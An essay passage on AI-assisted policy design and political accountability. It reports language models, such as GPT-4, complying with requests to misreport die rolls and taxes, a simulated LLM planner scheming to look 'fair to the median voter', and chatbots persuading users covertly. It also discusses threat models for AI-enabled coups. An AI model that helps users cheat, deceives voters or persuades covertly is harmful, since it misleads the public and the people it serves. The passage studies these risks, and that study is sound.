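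Somebody must therefore enforce the rules, and somebody must watch the enforcer, which suggests an endless chain of guards. Hurwicz saw several ways for the chain to end. If corrupt police answer to an elected supervisor, voters can dismiss the supervisor, who then has a reason to control the police. Three guards can watch each other in a circle. Ambition sometimes helps too. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials, many hoping for promotion, organised a sting. Finally, some people, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", refuse to act corruptly and have enough power or standing to stop others. He thought such people existed but were rare.

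An AI that designs policies can improve the legal game without strengthening any of these safeguards, and the policy-maker using it may prefer to weaken them.

### A politician whom citizens can only dismiss

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008), in *Political Economy of Mechanisms*, studied an economy in which voters are the only guard. Each period has three steps:

1. Citizens decide how much to work, and their work produces output.
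2. The politician decides how much of the output to keep, how much to leave to citizens and how much to invest.
3. Citizens vote to keep the politician or replace him.

The politician sets taxes after people have worked, so any tax schedule he announced beforehand is only a promise. He can choose any schedule, including ones far more complicated than a flat rate. In effect, he already has a perfect design tool, so the problem that remains in the model is that he may not keep his promise.

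The worst he can do is take everything and lose office. To prevent this, citizens must leave him enough to look forward to:

$$\sum_{s=0}^{\infty}\delta^{s}\,v(x_{t+s})\ \ge\ v\big(F(K_t,L_t)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the rent, the output he keeps for himself, and $v$ is his utility from it. The economy's total output from capital and labour in period $t$ is $F(K_t,L_t)$, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to next year relative to this one. The left side is the value of staying in office on the agreed terms, and the right side is the value of seizing all the output today. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the sustainability constraint. They assume that a dismissed politician cannot invest what he took. If he could, seizing the output would be more tempting and the constraint harder to meet.

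Citizens therefore pay the politician not to steal, and the payment grows with output because there is more to steal in a richer economy. This gives them a reason to produce less. The last hour of work is worth barely more than the effort it takes, so giving it up loses them almost nothing but reduces the payment substantially. The effect resembles a tax on labour. In the best equilibrium for citizens, the first politician stays in office forever, since a long future gives him the most to lose.

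Whether the distortion fades depends on how patient politicians are compared with citizens. If politicians care about the future at least as much as citizens do, citizens can postpone the rewards. A reward promised for year ten restrains the politician in year ten and in every year before it, so it restrains him for longer than a reward given today. The distortion then disappears in the long run, although the politician still collects his rent. If politicians are less patient than citizens, the distortion lasts forever and discourages investment as well as work. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that politicians often are, or act, more short-sighted than citizens, so the second case is hard to dismiss.

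The voting rule matters too. Earlier models usually had citizens re-elect anyone who met a fixed standard. In a version of the economy without capital, Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the terms stay the same every year, the distortion never disappears, however patient the politician is.

To illustrate the difference, suppose one unit of labour produces one unit of output, the effort of supplying $L$ units lowers citizens' utility by $L^2/2$, and the politician's utility equals his rent. Everyone has $\delta = 0.9$. Without a politician to pay, citizens would work 1 unit and have a utility of 0.5 a year.

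Under fixed terms, a yearly rent of $x$ is worth $x/(1-0.9) = 10x$ to the politician. It must be worth at least as much as the year's output, so he needs 10% of output every year. Citizens respond as they would to a 10% tax. They work 0.9 units, he keeps 0.09, and their utility is 0.405. When citizens can postpone the reward, the best plan looks like this:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
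|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Politician's rent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Output starts low because the distant reward is not yet valuable enough to protect a larger output. It reaches its efficient level in the sixth year. With the same discounting, citizens' total over all future years is 4.23 instead of 4.05.

The citizens in the model are identical, see everything the politician does and always agree on whether to dismiss him. Real voters have less information and disagree more, so these results are probably close to the best that elections alone could achieve. A companion paper, *Markets Versus Governments* (2006), extends the results, under extra assumptions about preferences, to a benevolent government that cannot commit to its future taxes. Replacing a selfish politician with a benevolent one may therefore not solve the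 whole problem, which is one reason for the interest in cryptographic methods of binding officials to an announced rule.

### What changes when the politician has AI

In the example, a better design tool can benefit everyone. Suppose AI-designed policies raise the output of each unit of labour by 10% and change nothing else. The politician still needs 10% of output, and citizens work more because work pays better. His rent and their utility both rise by 21%, so a selfish politician would adopt such policies and citizens would be right to welcome them.

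Now suppose that the same technology also makes him harder to remove. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that citizens can always dismiss a politician who breaks the agreement. Let the chance of success be $q$ instead, and let $\eta$ be the share of output he can seize before anyone stops him. If staying in office on the agreed terms is worth $V$, a politician who seizes $\eta Y$ from an output of $Y$ keeps his job with probability $1-q$, and behaves only if

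$$V \ge \eta Y + (1-q)\,\delta V.$$

Under fixed terms $V = x/(1-\delta)$, so the smallest share of output that keeps him honest is

$$\frac{x}{Y} = \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{1-(1-q)\,\delta}.$$

The table keeps $\delta = 0.9$ and lets him seize everything ($\eta = 1$).

| Output per unit of labour | Chance that dismissal works | Politician's share | Politician's rent | Citizens' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
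| 1.0 | certain | 10% | 0.090 | 0.405 |
| 1.1 | certain | 10% | 0.109 | 0.490 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2 | 18% | 0.180 | 0.405 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 5 | 36% | 0.278 | 0.250 |

When the chance of dismissal falls to one half, citizens lose exactly what the better policies had given them, and the politician's rent is double its original level. If he could have only one of the two changes, he would choose weaker elections, which would raise his rent to 0.149 even without better policies. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but the comparison suggests that such a politician may find AI less attractive for designing taxes than for protecting himself from voters.

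*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this protection. Governments look after people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over these roles, governments have less reason to listen to people. This can happen gradually, even if no AI system plots against anyone. In the example, citizens who expected the politician to seize everything would stop working and leave him with nothing. That threat restrains him less if machines keep producing without them.

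Machine output need not harm citizens, though. If elections still work, voters can insist on a share of it, and in the model they would be better off than before. The argument therefore depends on whether people keep the power to dismiss a government that no longer needs their labour. That power has rested partly on soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd and clerks who refuse to falsify a vote count.

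Some of this resistance depends on privacy. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes civil servants as a neglected defence of democracy, because they can resist abuses when politicians cannot fully observe them. These civil servants resemble Hurwicz's intervenors. AI tools can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, which can help leaders identify officials they consider disloyal and punish or remove them.

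The same surveillance can also catch corrupt officials. Gunitsky (2026) recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Whether such a system serves the public depends on who receives the alerts and which conduct triggers them.

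Gunitsky doubts that AI will free autocrats from unreliable subordinates. Engineers must build and maintain the systems, and the ruler usually cannot judge their work. The engineers can decide which threats he sees, delay a warning or let a system fail at a moment that suits a rival. Gunitsky and his co-author Bruce Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. So the ruler still depends on guards who could turn on him, and the problem may be worse than before because there are fewer guards and he understands less of what they do. Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies, which can cut them off.

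Citizens can use AI too. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, calls AI a crucial tool of repression but argues that it also helps people organise and expose corruption, which makes it much harder for autocrats to govern in secret. In the example, this would raise $q$. The balance between these effects probably differs between countries, since exposing a corrupt minister achieves more where courts and voters can act on it.

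### Giving a machine a goal instead of an order

A politician who wants to cheat usually has to ask someone for help, which is uncomfortable. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI makes cheating easier. In a standard honesty test, participants privately saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one US cent per point reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earns 60.

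In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule stating which number to report for each roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. The reports were honest in one set, occasionally dishonest in another and always six in the third. The rest turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results for those who did were almost the same as in the first.

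| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Machine, following an explicit rule | about 75% |
| Machine, trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| Machine, given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral discomfort with cheating. A person who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to acknowledge that she is lying. If she uses the dial instead, she only asks for profit, and the machine determines how to misreport the rolls.

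Of these methods, the dial is the closest to the written objective of an AI designer. A minister who wants a tax exemption that benefits his friends must write it down if he drafts the schedule by hand, but with an AI designer he can raise the weight on investment income and let the search find the exemption. The experiments make it plausible that more officials would use an AI designer this way than would write the exemption themselves, but they did not test officials, and the participants risked neither their careers nor prosecution. Participants also did not seek out the vaguer methods in order to cheat. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could use the dial or the examples, but about half delegated whichever method was offered.

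Plain language had a milder effect than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the share was similar for humans and machines. In a fourth study, participants earned money and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended to have the machine declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. The gap is small, but two percentage points of declared income would matter to a tax authority.

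The agents themselves differed far more. The researchers paid human agents to follow instructions, and many still refused to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives these rates of compliance with requests to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
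| Tax declaration | 26% | 61% |

The humans who refused gave up money to do so. They are intervenors on a very small scale, and a policy-maker loses them by replacing staff with machines like these. Three other models also mostly complied in the die-roll task: Llama 3.3 in 79% of cases, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98%. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about the systems that governments could use now, though the human results will not go out of date in the same way.

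Köbis and colleagues also tried warning the models, and found that a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness helped less than a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls. The prohibition worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's own instructions. In government, the user is the official whose abuse the prohibition is meant to prevent. A supplier could add the text automatically, but it would have to know in advance which abuse to forbid, and there are more ways to design a self-serving policy than to misreport a die roll.

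Vague instructions may also help an official justify a policy to the public. Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist so that its user could choose any policy objective, so their warning that someone could increase inequality and hide behind the AI applies here. A minister who sets weights that favour large incomes could truthfully tell parliament that the system compared millions of tax schedules and that this one scored best, without mentioning that he chose how they were scored. Even the AI Economist's designers found its schedules hard to explain, so a minister's vagueness would not look suspicious. Publishing the objective would weaken this excuse, though an official could still defend a self-serving objective as a value judgement.

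### More capable agencies with the same incentives

Most policy comes from agencies, where many officials prepare a decision and must give reasons for it. In 2026, the legal scholar Nick Caputo and the economist James Broughel debated in the magazine *Pax Machina* whether AI would make these agencies better. Caputo had described bureaucracy as society's way of perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering at scale, and argued that AI could improve all four and make agencies "scrutable", or open to inspection. But he had also warned in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) that people may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether they serve the user's interests.

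Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replied that Caputo had modelled how an agency turns staff, data and time into decisions (its production function) but not what its officials want from those decisions (their objective functions). AI improves the production function, but if officials' aims stay the same, Broughel expects government to become more active without becoming more effective. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues gives an extreme case, in which a politician already has perfect tools and his aims still harm citizens.

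Broughel's main example is the American practice of inviting public comments on proposed regulations. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. AI lets anybody produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's theory of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. Agencies may likewise start to discount every comment, and informed people would then stop writing them.

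Fraud on this scale was possible before modern AI. The New York Attorney General found that almost 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fabricated. Large companies had also long dominated the comment process, sometimes by overwhelming agencies with technical material, and cheap AI could let smaller groups compete with them. But as Broughel points out, AI also makes comments easier to fake, so an agency that wants to learn what citizens know can no longer rely on them as it once did.

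His other objection is that Caputo's hope of scrutiny depends on agencies publishing the reasons their officials acted on. If an agency has already settled on a rule to please an industry, AI can write a longer and better justification for it, complete with a cost-benefit analysis. Readers would learn less about why the agency chose the rule, even though they would see more reasoning.

Caputo conceded much of this in a note published with the reply, accepting that greater capability might not bring greater accountability and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he argued that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies directly, which would give officials a reason to behave better. This would add guards to Hurwicz's circle without relying on the existing ones to improve.

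Broughel seems right about an agency that adopts AI on its own, since the technology gives its officials no reason to open themselves to scrutiny. Caputo's answer is more promising, but outside overseers need access to the objective, the data and the rejected alternatives, as well as a capable AI system. If an agency releases only its polished justification, the overseers' AI has little evidence to examine. The overseers must also want to investigate, and a legislature whose majority benefits from a rule may prefer not to.

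### An AI that refuses illegal orders

If human intervenors are becoming easier to replace, perhaps AI systems could take over their role. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to act illegally on their users' behalf. In Hurwicz's terms, this would remove many illegal moves from the true game and bring it closer to the legal game.

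Refusals could benefit citizens beyond blocking the refused orders. The politician in the earlier example needs 10% of output to behave because he could otherwise seize all of it. If his AI systems refuse to help and he can seize only half ($\eta = 0.5$), he needs just 5%. His yearly rent falls from 0.090 to 0.048, and citizens' utility rises from 0.405 to 0.451, because citizens can give him less when he has less to gain from misbehaving. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a cap on what the politician can take would not change their qualitative results, so some distortion would remain.

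However, a law-following AI does little against self-interest that stays within the law. In the flat-tax economy with three earners, an official who pocketed the revenue would be stealing, and an AI that handled the payments should refuse to help. Now suppose the richest earner funds the official's campaign, and the official wants a tax rate of 0. He tells the AI designer to maximise the sum of utilities, which gives that rate and leaves the poorest earner far worse off than a rate of 0.46 would. The official can publish an accurate account of the objective, the code and the results, and many honest people would also choose to maximise the sum of utilities.

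Every rate from 0 to 0.46 in that economy is the best one for some set of non-negative weights on the three citizens, so a self-interested policy-maker can pick a rate first and then find weights that justify it. Other self-serving choices are often lawful too, such as timing a benefit to arrive before an election or sending a subsidy to marginal districts. A government with a large enough majority can also legalise a choice before ordering it, though constitutional limits make this harder in some countries than in others.

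Even an illegal scheme may look lawful to the AI designer. An instruction to maximise revenue is lawful, and the designer may never get evidence that someone else will divert the money later. To prevent the theft, the AI systems that make the payments would also have to follow the law, or the designer would need much more information about how officials will use its proposals.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses a more extreme danger, an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. It proposes rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several parties the power to stop an abuse. Such rules could go beyond existing law, for instance by forbidding officials to use a government's AI designer to improve their chances of re-election, but that rule would be hard to apply because good policies also win votes. An AI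 designer that refused every lawful order given for selfish reasons would have to judge the motives of elected officials, and whoever trained it would gain a veto over policy that voters had not granted.

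## Can citizens keep control by voting on the objective?

If officials can misuse the power to choose an objective, citizens could take over that choice by voting on it. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a framework called Social Environment Design, which repeats five steps:

1. Citizens report their values.
2. A voting rule uses the reports to pick a social welfare function from a fixed menu.
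3. The AI designer sets taxes or other rules to maximise that function.
4. People live under the rules for a while, each pursuing their own interests.
5. A new round begins where the last one ended, with a new vote.

In Democratic AI, people voted on finished rules, whereas here they vote on what the rules should achieve. This is a sensible division of labour because most people have some idea of what they want from a tax schedule, even though few can predict what it will do.

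In step 3, the AI designer solves

$$\max_{\phi}\ w(\phi,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\phi_0,\phi)\le\delta,\qquad \mu_0^{P(\phi)}=\Delta(s_T).$$

$w$ is the welfare function that won the vote, $\phi$ is the policy (a list of tax rates, say), and $\pi$ describes how everybody behaves under it. $D$ measures the distance between the new policy and a starting policy $\phi_0$, and $\delta$ is the furthest the policy may move in a round. The last condition requires the economy that the policy creates, $P(\phi)$, to start in $s_T$, the state in which the previous round ended, so the designer can't assume away a debt or an empty pension fund.

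In the earlier economy of three earners, suppose the tax rate starts at 0, citizens vote for the egalitarian objective, and $\delta$ is 0.1. The best rate for the poorest earner is 0.46, but the designer can raise the rate by at most 0.1 per round, so it reaches 0.46 only in the fifth round. This gives citizens four chances to change their minds, but it also slows down a majority that wants to undo a bad policy. The rate can climb this way only if $\phi_0$ is updated to the latest policy after each round. Zhang and colleagues define $\phi_0$ only as an initial action, and if it stayed at 0, the rate could never rise above 0.1.

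### Seven apple pickers

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a game in which seven simulated players pick apples. An apple grows back more readily when others are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Each player gains by picking quickly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The AI designer sets tax rates for three brackets of apple income and shares out the revenue equally.

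Each player has a fixed level of selfishness between 0 and 1. The most selfish care only about their own apples after tax, and the others also value the apples of players they can see. If $a_i$ is the number of apples that player $i$ collects, the designer maximises

$$\eta\sum_i a_i+(1-\eta)\min_i a_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the players' average selfishness. At $\eta=1$ only the total matters, and at $\eta=0$ only the player with the fewest apples does.

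An average of 0.5 is not an even compromise between the total and the minimum, because the total covers seven players and the minimum covers one. At $\eta=0.5$, the designer would accept a policy that adds 7 apples to the total and takes 6 from the poorest player. Whoever sets the scale of each term can therefore bias the result before anyone votes.

The program also reads each player's selfishness and takes the average, instead of having the players vote. Selfishness is a poor guide to how a player would vote, since a selfish player who picks few apples would benefit from an objective that favours the poorest.

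Zhang and colleagues left $\delta$ out of the game. They released the code but reported no experimental results, because they meant the paper as a research agenda. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) later had a language model set three tax rates in a similar game, but with a fixed objective, so its experiments did not test the vote.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The idea of separating goals from methods comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that betting markets choose the policies. Gross domestic product might do as a first measure, and representatives could add health, leisure or inequality. Hanson did not want to put experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests. A market instead pays anyone who corrects a mistaken price.

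Each proposal would have two markets where people bet on future welfare. Bets in the first would stand only if the proposal passed, and bets in the second only if it was rejected. If the price were clearly higher in the first market, the proposal would become law.

The main objection is that these prices do not measure what a policy causes. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives an example with two coins. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar to those who bet on it if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better one to flip, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the market will flip it, and she will win.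 If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will flip A, and she will get her money back. A risky policy can look better than a safe one for the same reason.

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that such prices mislead, but he attributed the problem to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. He would avoid this by announcing the time of a decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision should be made, each possible time could have its own market, with waiting as one of the options.

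*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this is not enough, because the market's approval can itself carry information. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square that would slightly lower welfare. If traders believe a market would approve such a project only in good times, they will expect high welfare whenever it passes, and their bets will make it pass. Hanson's rules on timing do not obviously prevent this, since the information comes from the trading itself. It is hard to know how often traders would come to hold such beliefs, because futarchy has not been tried as a form of government.

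An AI designer that uses a simulation avoids this confusion because it can build the bull in one copy of the economy, leave it out of another and compare the two. The comparison measures the bull's effect, though only in the simulated economy.

### What the vote leaves to the policy-maker

The AI designer in Social Environment Design maximises the objective that wins the vote because Zhang and colleagues define it that way. Nothing in the framework makes a real government give that objective to its AI designer or adopt the resulting policy, and a ruler who cannot commit to a tax rate cannot commit to the result of this vote either.

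The voting rule also has room for the policy-maker's own wishes. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$w=f(\theta_1,\theta_{-1}),$$

where $\theta_{-1}$ stands for the values that citizens report and $\theta_1$ for the preferences of the principal, their name for the player who sets policy. They include $\theta_1$ to allow for a form of "moral objectivity", and to cover cases such as an auction whose organiser wants only revenue. But they set no limit on how much it counts. A function that ignores every citizen and returns the principal's favourite objective still fits the definition, so citizens would need to see $f$ before they could call the system democratic.

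Someone must also choose which objectives citizens can vote on. Suppose the three earners choose between the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives, which lead to tax rates of 0, 0.28 and 0.46, and each votes for whichever gives them the highest utility. The poorest earner likes the egalitarian objective best and the richest likes the utilitarian one best. The middle earner ranks Nash first, egalitarian second and utilitarian last. Nash therefore beats each of the others by two votes to one in a head-to-head vote.

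Suppose an official who wants a larger budget leaves Nash off the menu. The middle earner then votes with the poorest, the egalitarian objective wins, and revenue rises from 4.23 to 5.22, close to the maximum of 5.25. The official gets nearly the budget he wanted, even though everyone voted honestly and the AI designer did as it was told. But an official who wanted a rate of 0 could not get it from any menu that included either of the other two objectives, because the poorest and middle earners would both vote against it.

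After the vote, someone has to measure whether the policy worked. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson's longer account of futarchy, would give this job to agencies independent of other institutions, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption. It would also let courts strike down some changes to the definition of welfare. An official who controls the statistics can make almost any policy look successful, so Social Environment Design would need similar safeguards.

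An AI designer might also influence what citizens want. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) considers a tax system that would experiment continuously on the population, and warns that the feedback could shape people's preferences as well as their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' designer maximises only the current round's objective, so it gains nothing by steering the next vote. They leave longer horizons to future work. A designer scored over many rounds would do better if citizens came to prefer goals that are easy to reach.

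### Voters who exaggerate

Even with a fair menu and an obedient AI designer, citizens may not report their values truthfully. Suppose five citizens vote on a number between 0 and 1, such as $\eta$ in the apple game, and want 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.48, which the first citizen finds too high, so she reports 0 instead of 0.2 and brings the average down to 0.44.

The others can exaggerate too. If the three lowest all report 0 and the two highest report 1, the average is 0.4, and nobody can improve the result for themselves by changing their report. But we can learn very little from these reports about what these people value.

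The median, the middle report when they are in order, is 0.4, and this tactic does not move it. The citizen who wants 0.2 is already below the median, so reporting 0 changes nothing. She could move the median only by reporting more than 0.4, which would push it further from what she wants. Citizens above the median could likewise move it only away from what they want, and the citizen who wants 0.4 already has it.

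This works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite option and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black first studied such preferences in 1948. He showed that people can't gain by misreporting their favourite when the median is chosen, and that the median beats any other option in a head-to-head majority vote, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). Not everyone's preferences have this shape. Someone might prefer both excellent public services and no taxes at all to anything in between, because with no taxes she could buy services privately.

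The three earners do have single-peaked preferences over the tax rate. Their favourites are 0.46, 0.30 and 0, so the median gives the middle earner her favourite, 0.30. A vote on welfare functions can work the same way if the functions form a line. *Social Environment Design (SED)*, a conference talk on the framework, has citizens vote on the number $p$ in the family

$$W_p=\left(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

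At $p=1$, this function ranks policies the same way the utilitarian function does. It approaches the Nash function as $p$ goes to 0 and the egalitarian function as $p$ goes to $-\infty$. In the three-earner economy, a lower $p$ means a higher tax rate, so self-interest alone gives each earner a favourite $p$. Citizens voting on $p$ may therefore be choosing who pays more tax rather than expressing their values.

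A voting rule can give nobody a reason to lie and still favour some outcomes over others. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which people report only their favourite option. He showed that if such a rule treats voters alike, never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other, and gives nobody a reason to lie, it must take a median. The rule may first add fixed ballots, as long as there are fewer of them than voters. If the policy-maker adds four ballots of 0 to the five above, the median of all nine falls a long way, to 0.2, and still no citizen gains by lying.

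### When the options do not form a line

Many of the choices a government faces have no natural order. Suppose three citizens, or three equal groups of them, choose between growth, equality and clean air as the main objective:

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Growth | Equality | Clean air |
| Ben | Equality | Clean air | Growth |
| Cai | Clean air | Growth | Equality |

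Suppose two out of three citizens prefer growth to equality, two prefer equality to clean air, and two prefer clean air to growth. Each objective loses to another by majority vote, so there is no best one to give the AI designer. If officials hold a vote between two of the objectives and then a vote between the winner and the third, they can get any result they want by choosing the order.

Arrow's theorem shows that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no voting method except dictatorship can guarantee a consistent social ranking while meeting two reasonable conditions: it ranks one option above another if everyone does, and it compares two options using only how people rank those two.

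The problem remains even though an AI designer needs only one objective, not a full ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that every rule for choosing one winner from ranked ballots has at least one of the three defects listed in *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*: one voter decides everything, only two outcomes are possible, or someone can sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

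Ana's case shows how a voter can benefit from voting insincerely. Suppose the first vote is between growth and equality, and the winner then faces clean air. If everyone votes sincerely, growth wins the first vote but loses to clean air, Ana's last choice. If she votes for equality in the first round instead, equality wins and then beats clean air, so she gets her second choice.

The theorem proves that such opportunities exist, but not that they are common. Ana has to know how the others will vote, and in a country of millions a single ballot almost never decides the result. Parties and other organised groups are more likely to benefit because they have better information and can direct many votes. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their framework could make honest reporting even approximately the best choice. Restricting the menu to options that form a line, such as the values of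 $p$, can limit the problem, but then citizens cannot vote for clean air.

### Outvoted minorities

A majority can also use an honest vote to exploit everyone else. Karten and colleagues saw something like this in a version of the LLM Economist where simulated workers elect the planner that sets their taxes. Each candidate publishes its reasoning and a proposed tax schedule, and at the end of every tax year the workers vote for a planner and its platform rather than for a welfare function.

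In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other. Their utilities stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower. Karten and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the masses". In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a planner found a good tax schedule and drifted otherwise. Karten and colleagues suggest that this turnover can do better than a fixed schedule because the planners try more policies. They also say that elections stabilise long-run outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with so much turnover. These are single runs of a small language model, so they show what can happen but not how often.

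One candidate was a small example of a misaligned policy-maker. In its published reasoning, it planned to cut taxes on middle incomes and raise them slightly on incomes above $1 million, to protect its own money for reinvestment "while sounding fair to the median voter".

Voting on an objective could protect the third worker better than voting on a planner, but only if the menu of objectives is restricted. If citizens may choose any weights, two of them can vote to maximise their own utilities and ignore the third. They cannot do this if the menu contains only the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions, because swapping two people's utilities leaves the score unchanged under each. A majority can still choose whichever of these functions suits it, but it cannot single out a person to exploit. Control over the menu helped the official who wanted a larger budget, but it can also protect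 minorities if a constitution restricts the menu in advance.

A weakness of the median is that it ignores how far the minority's preferences are from the majority's. If three citizens want 0.1 and two want 0.9, the result is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if the two wanted 0.2. Averaging gives 0.42, which partly reflects the minority's preferences, but it also gives citizens a reason to exaggerate. Zhang and colleagues list how to represent minority views as an open problem. They do not require a majority vote, so other rules are possible.

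### Could AI sway the vote?

A median protects the result from people who misreport their preferences, but not from campaigns that change those preferences. If a campaign persuades the citizen who wants 0.4 to want 0.55, she will report 0.55 honestly. The median then rises from 0.4 to 0.55, while the average would rise only from 0.48 to 0.51. Campaigners who can identify the voters near the middle therefore have more to gain under a median than under an average, although in a large electorate they would have to persuade many of them.

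AI systems are already very good at persuading people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in online studies rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate test, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

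The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart.

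Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If citizens voted on the objective every year, a campaigner would have to persuade them again each time, but a campaign just before the vote could still decide the result.

For a chatbot to change people's views on a subject, they also have to discuss it with the chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use as they liked. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

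| Method | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in a hypothetical ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Covert persuasion did so little partly because the opportunity seldom arose. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. Even those who did moved much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

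A company could use a chatbot to persuade people more forcefully than Velez and colleagues did. They told their chatbot to be subtle and changed only its instructions, whereas further training can make a model more persuasive. But more forceful persuasion would be easier to detect. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and check whether its answers change.

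Neither study asked anyone about welfare functions. A vote on one would differ from an ordinary election because most people have no settled opinion about $p$ or $\eta$, and many would need help to understand the ballot. If the government provided a chatbot to explain it, millions of voters might have the kind of long, informative conversation that rarely happens by chance, and the policy-maker would have written the chatbot's instructions. Auditors from rival parties could test the chatbot before the vote. Limiting the length and speed of its replies would probably make it less persuasive, but also less helpful to voters who need the explanation.

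## Why can a policy optimised in simulation miss its goal in practice?

A policy can miss its goal even if citizens vote for a sound objective, an honest government passes it on to the AI designer, and the designer follows its instructions exactly. The written objective may be only a proxy for what citizens want, and the simulated economy in which the designer tests the policy may not behave like the real one.

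### The winner of a long search

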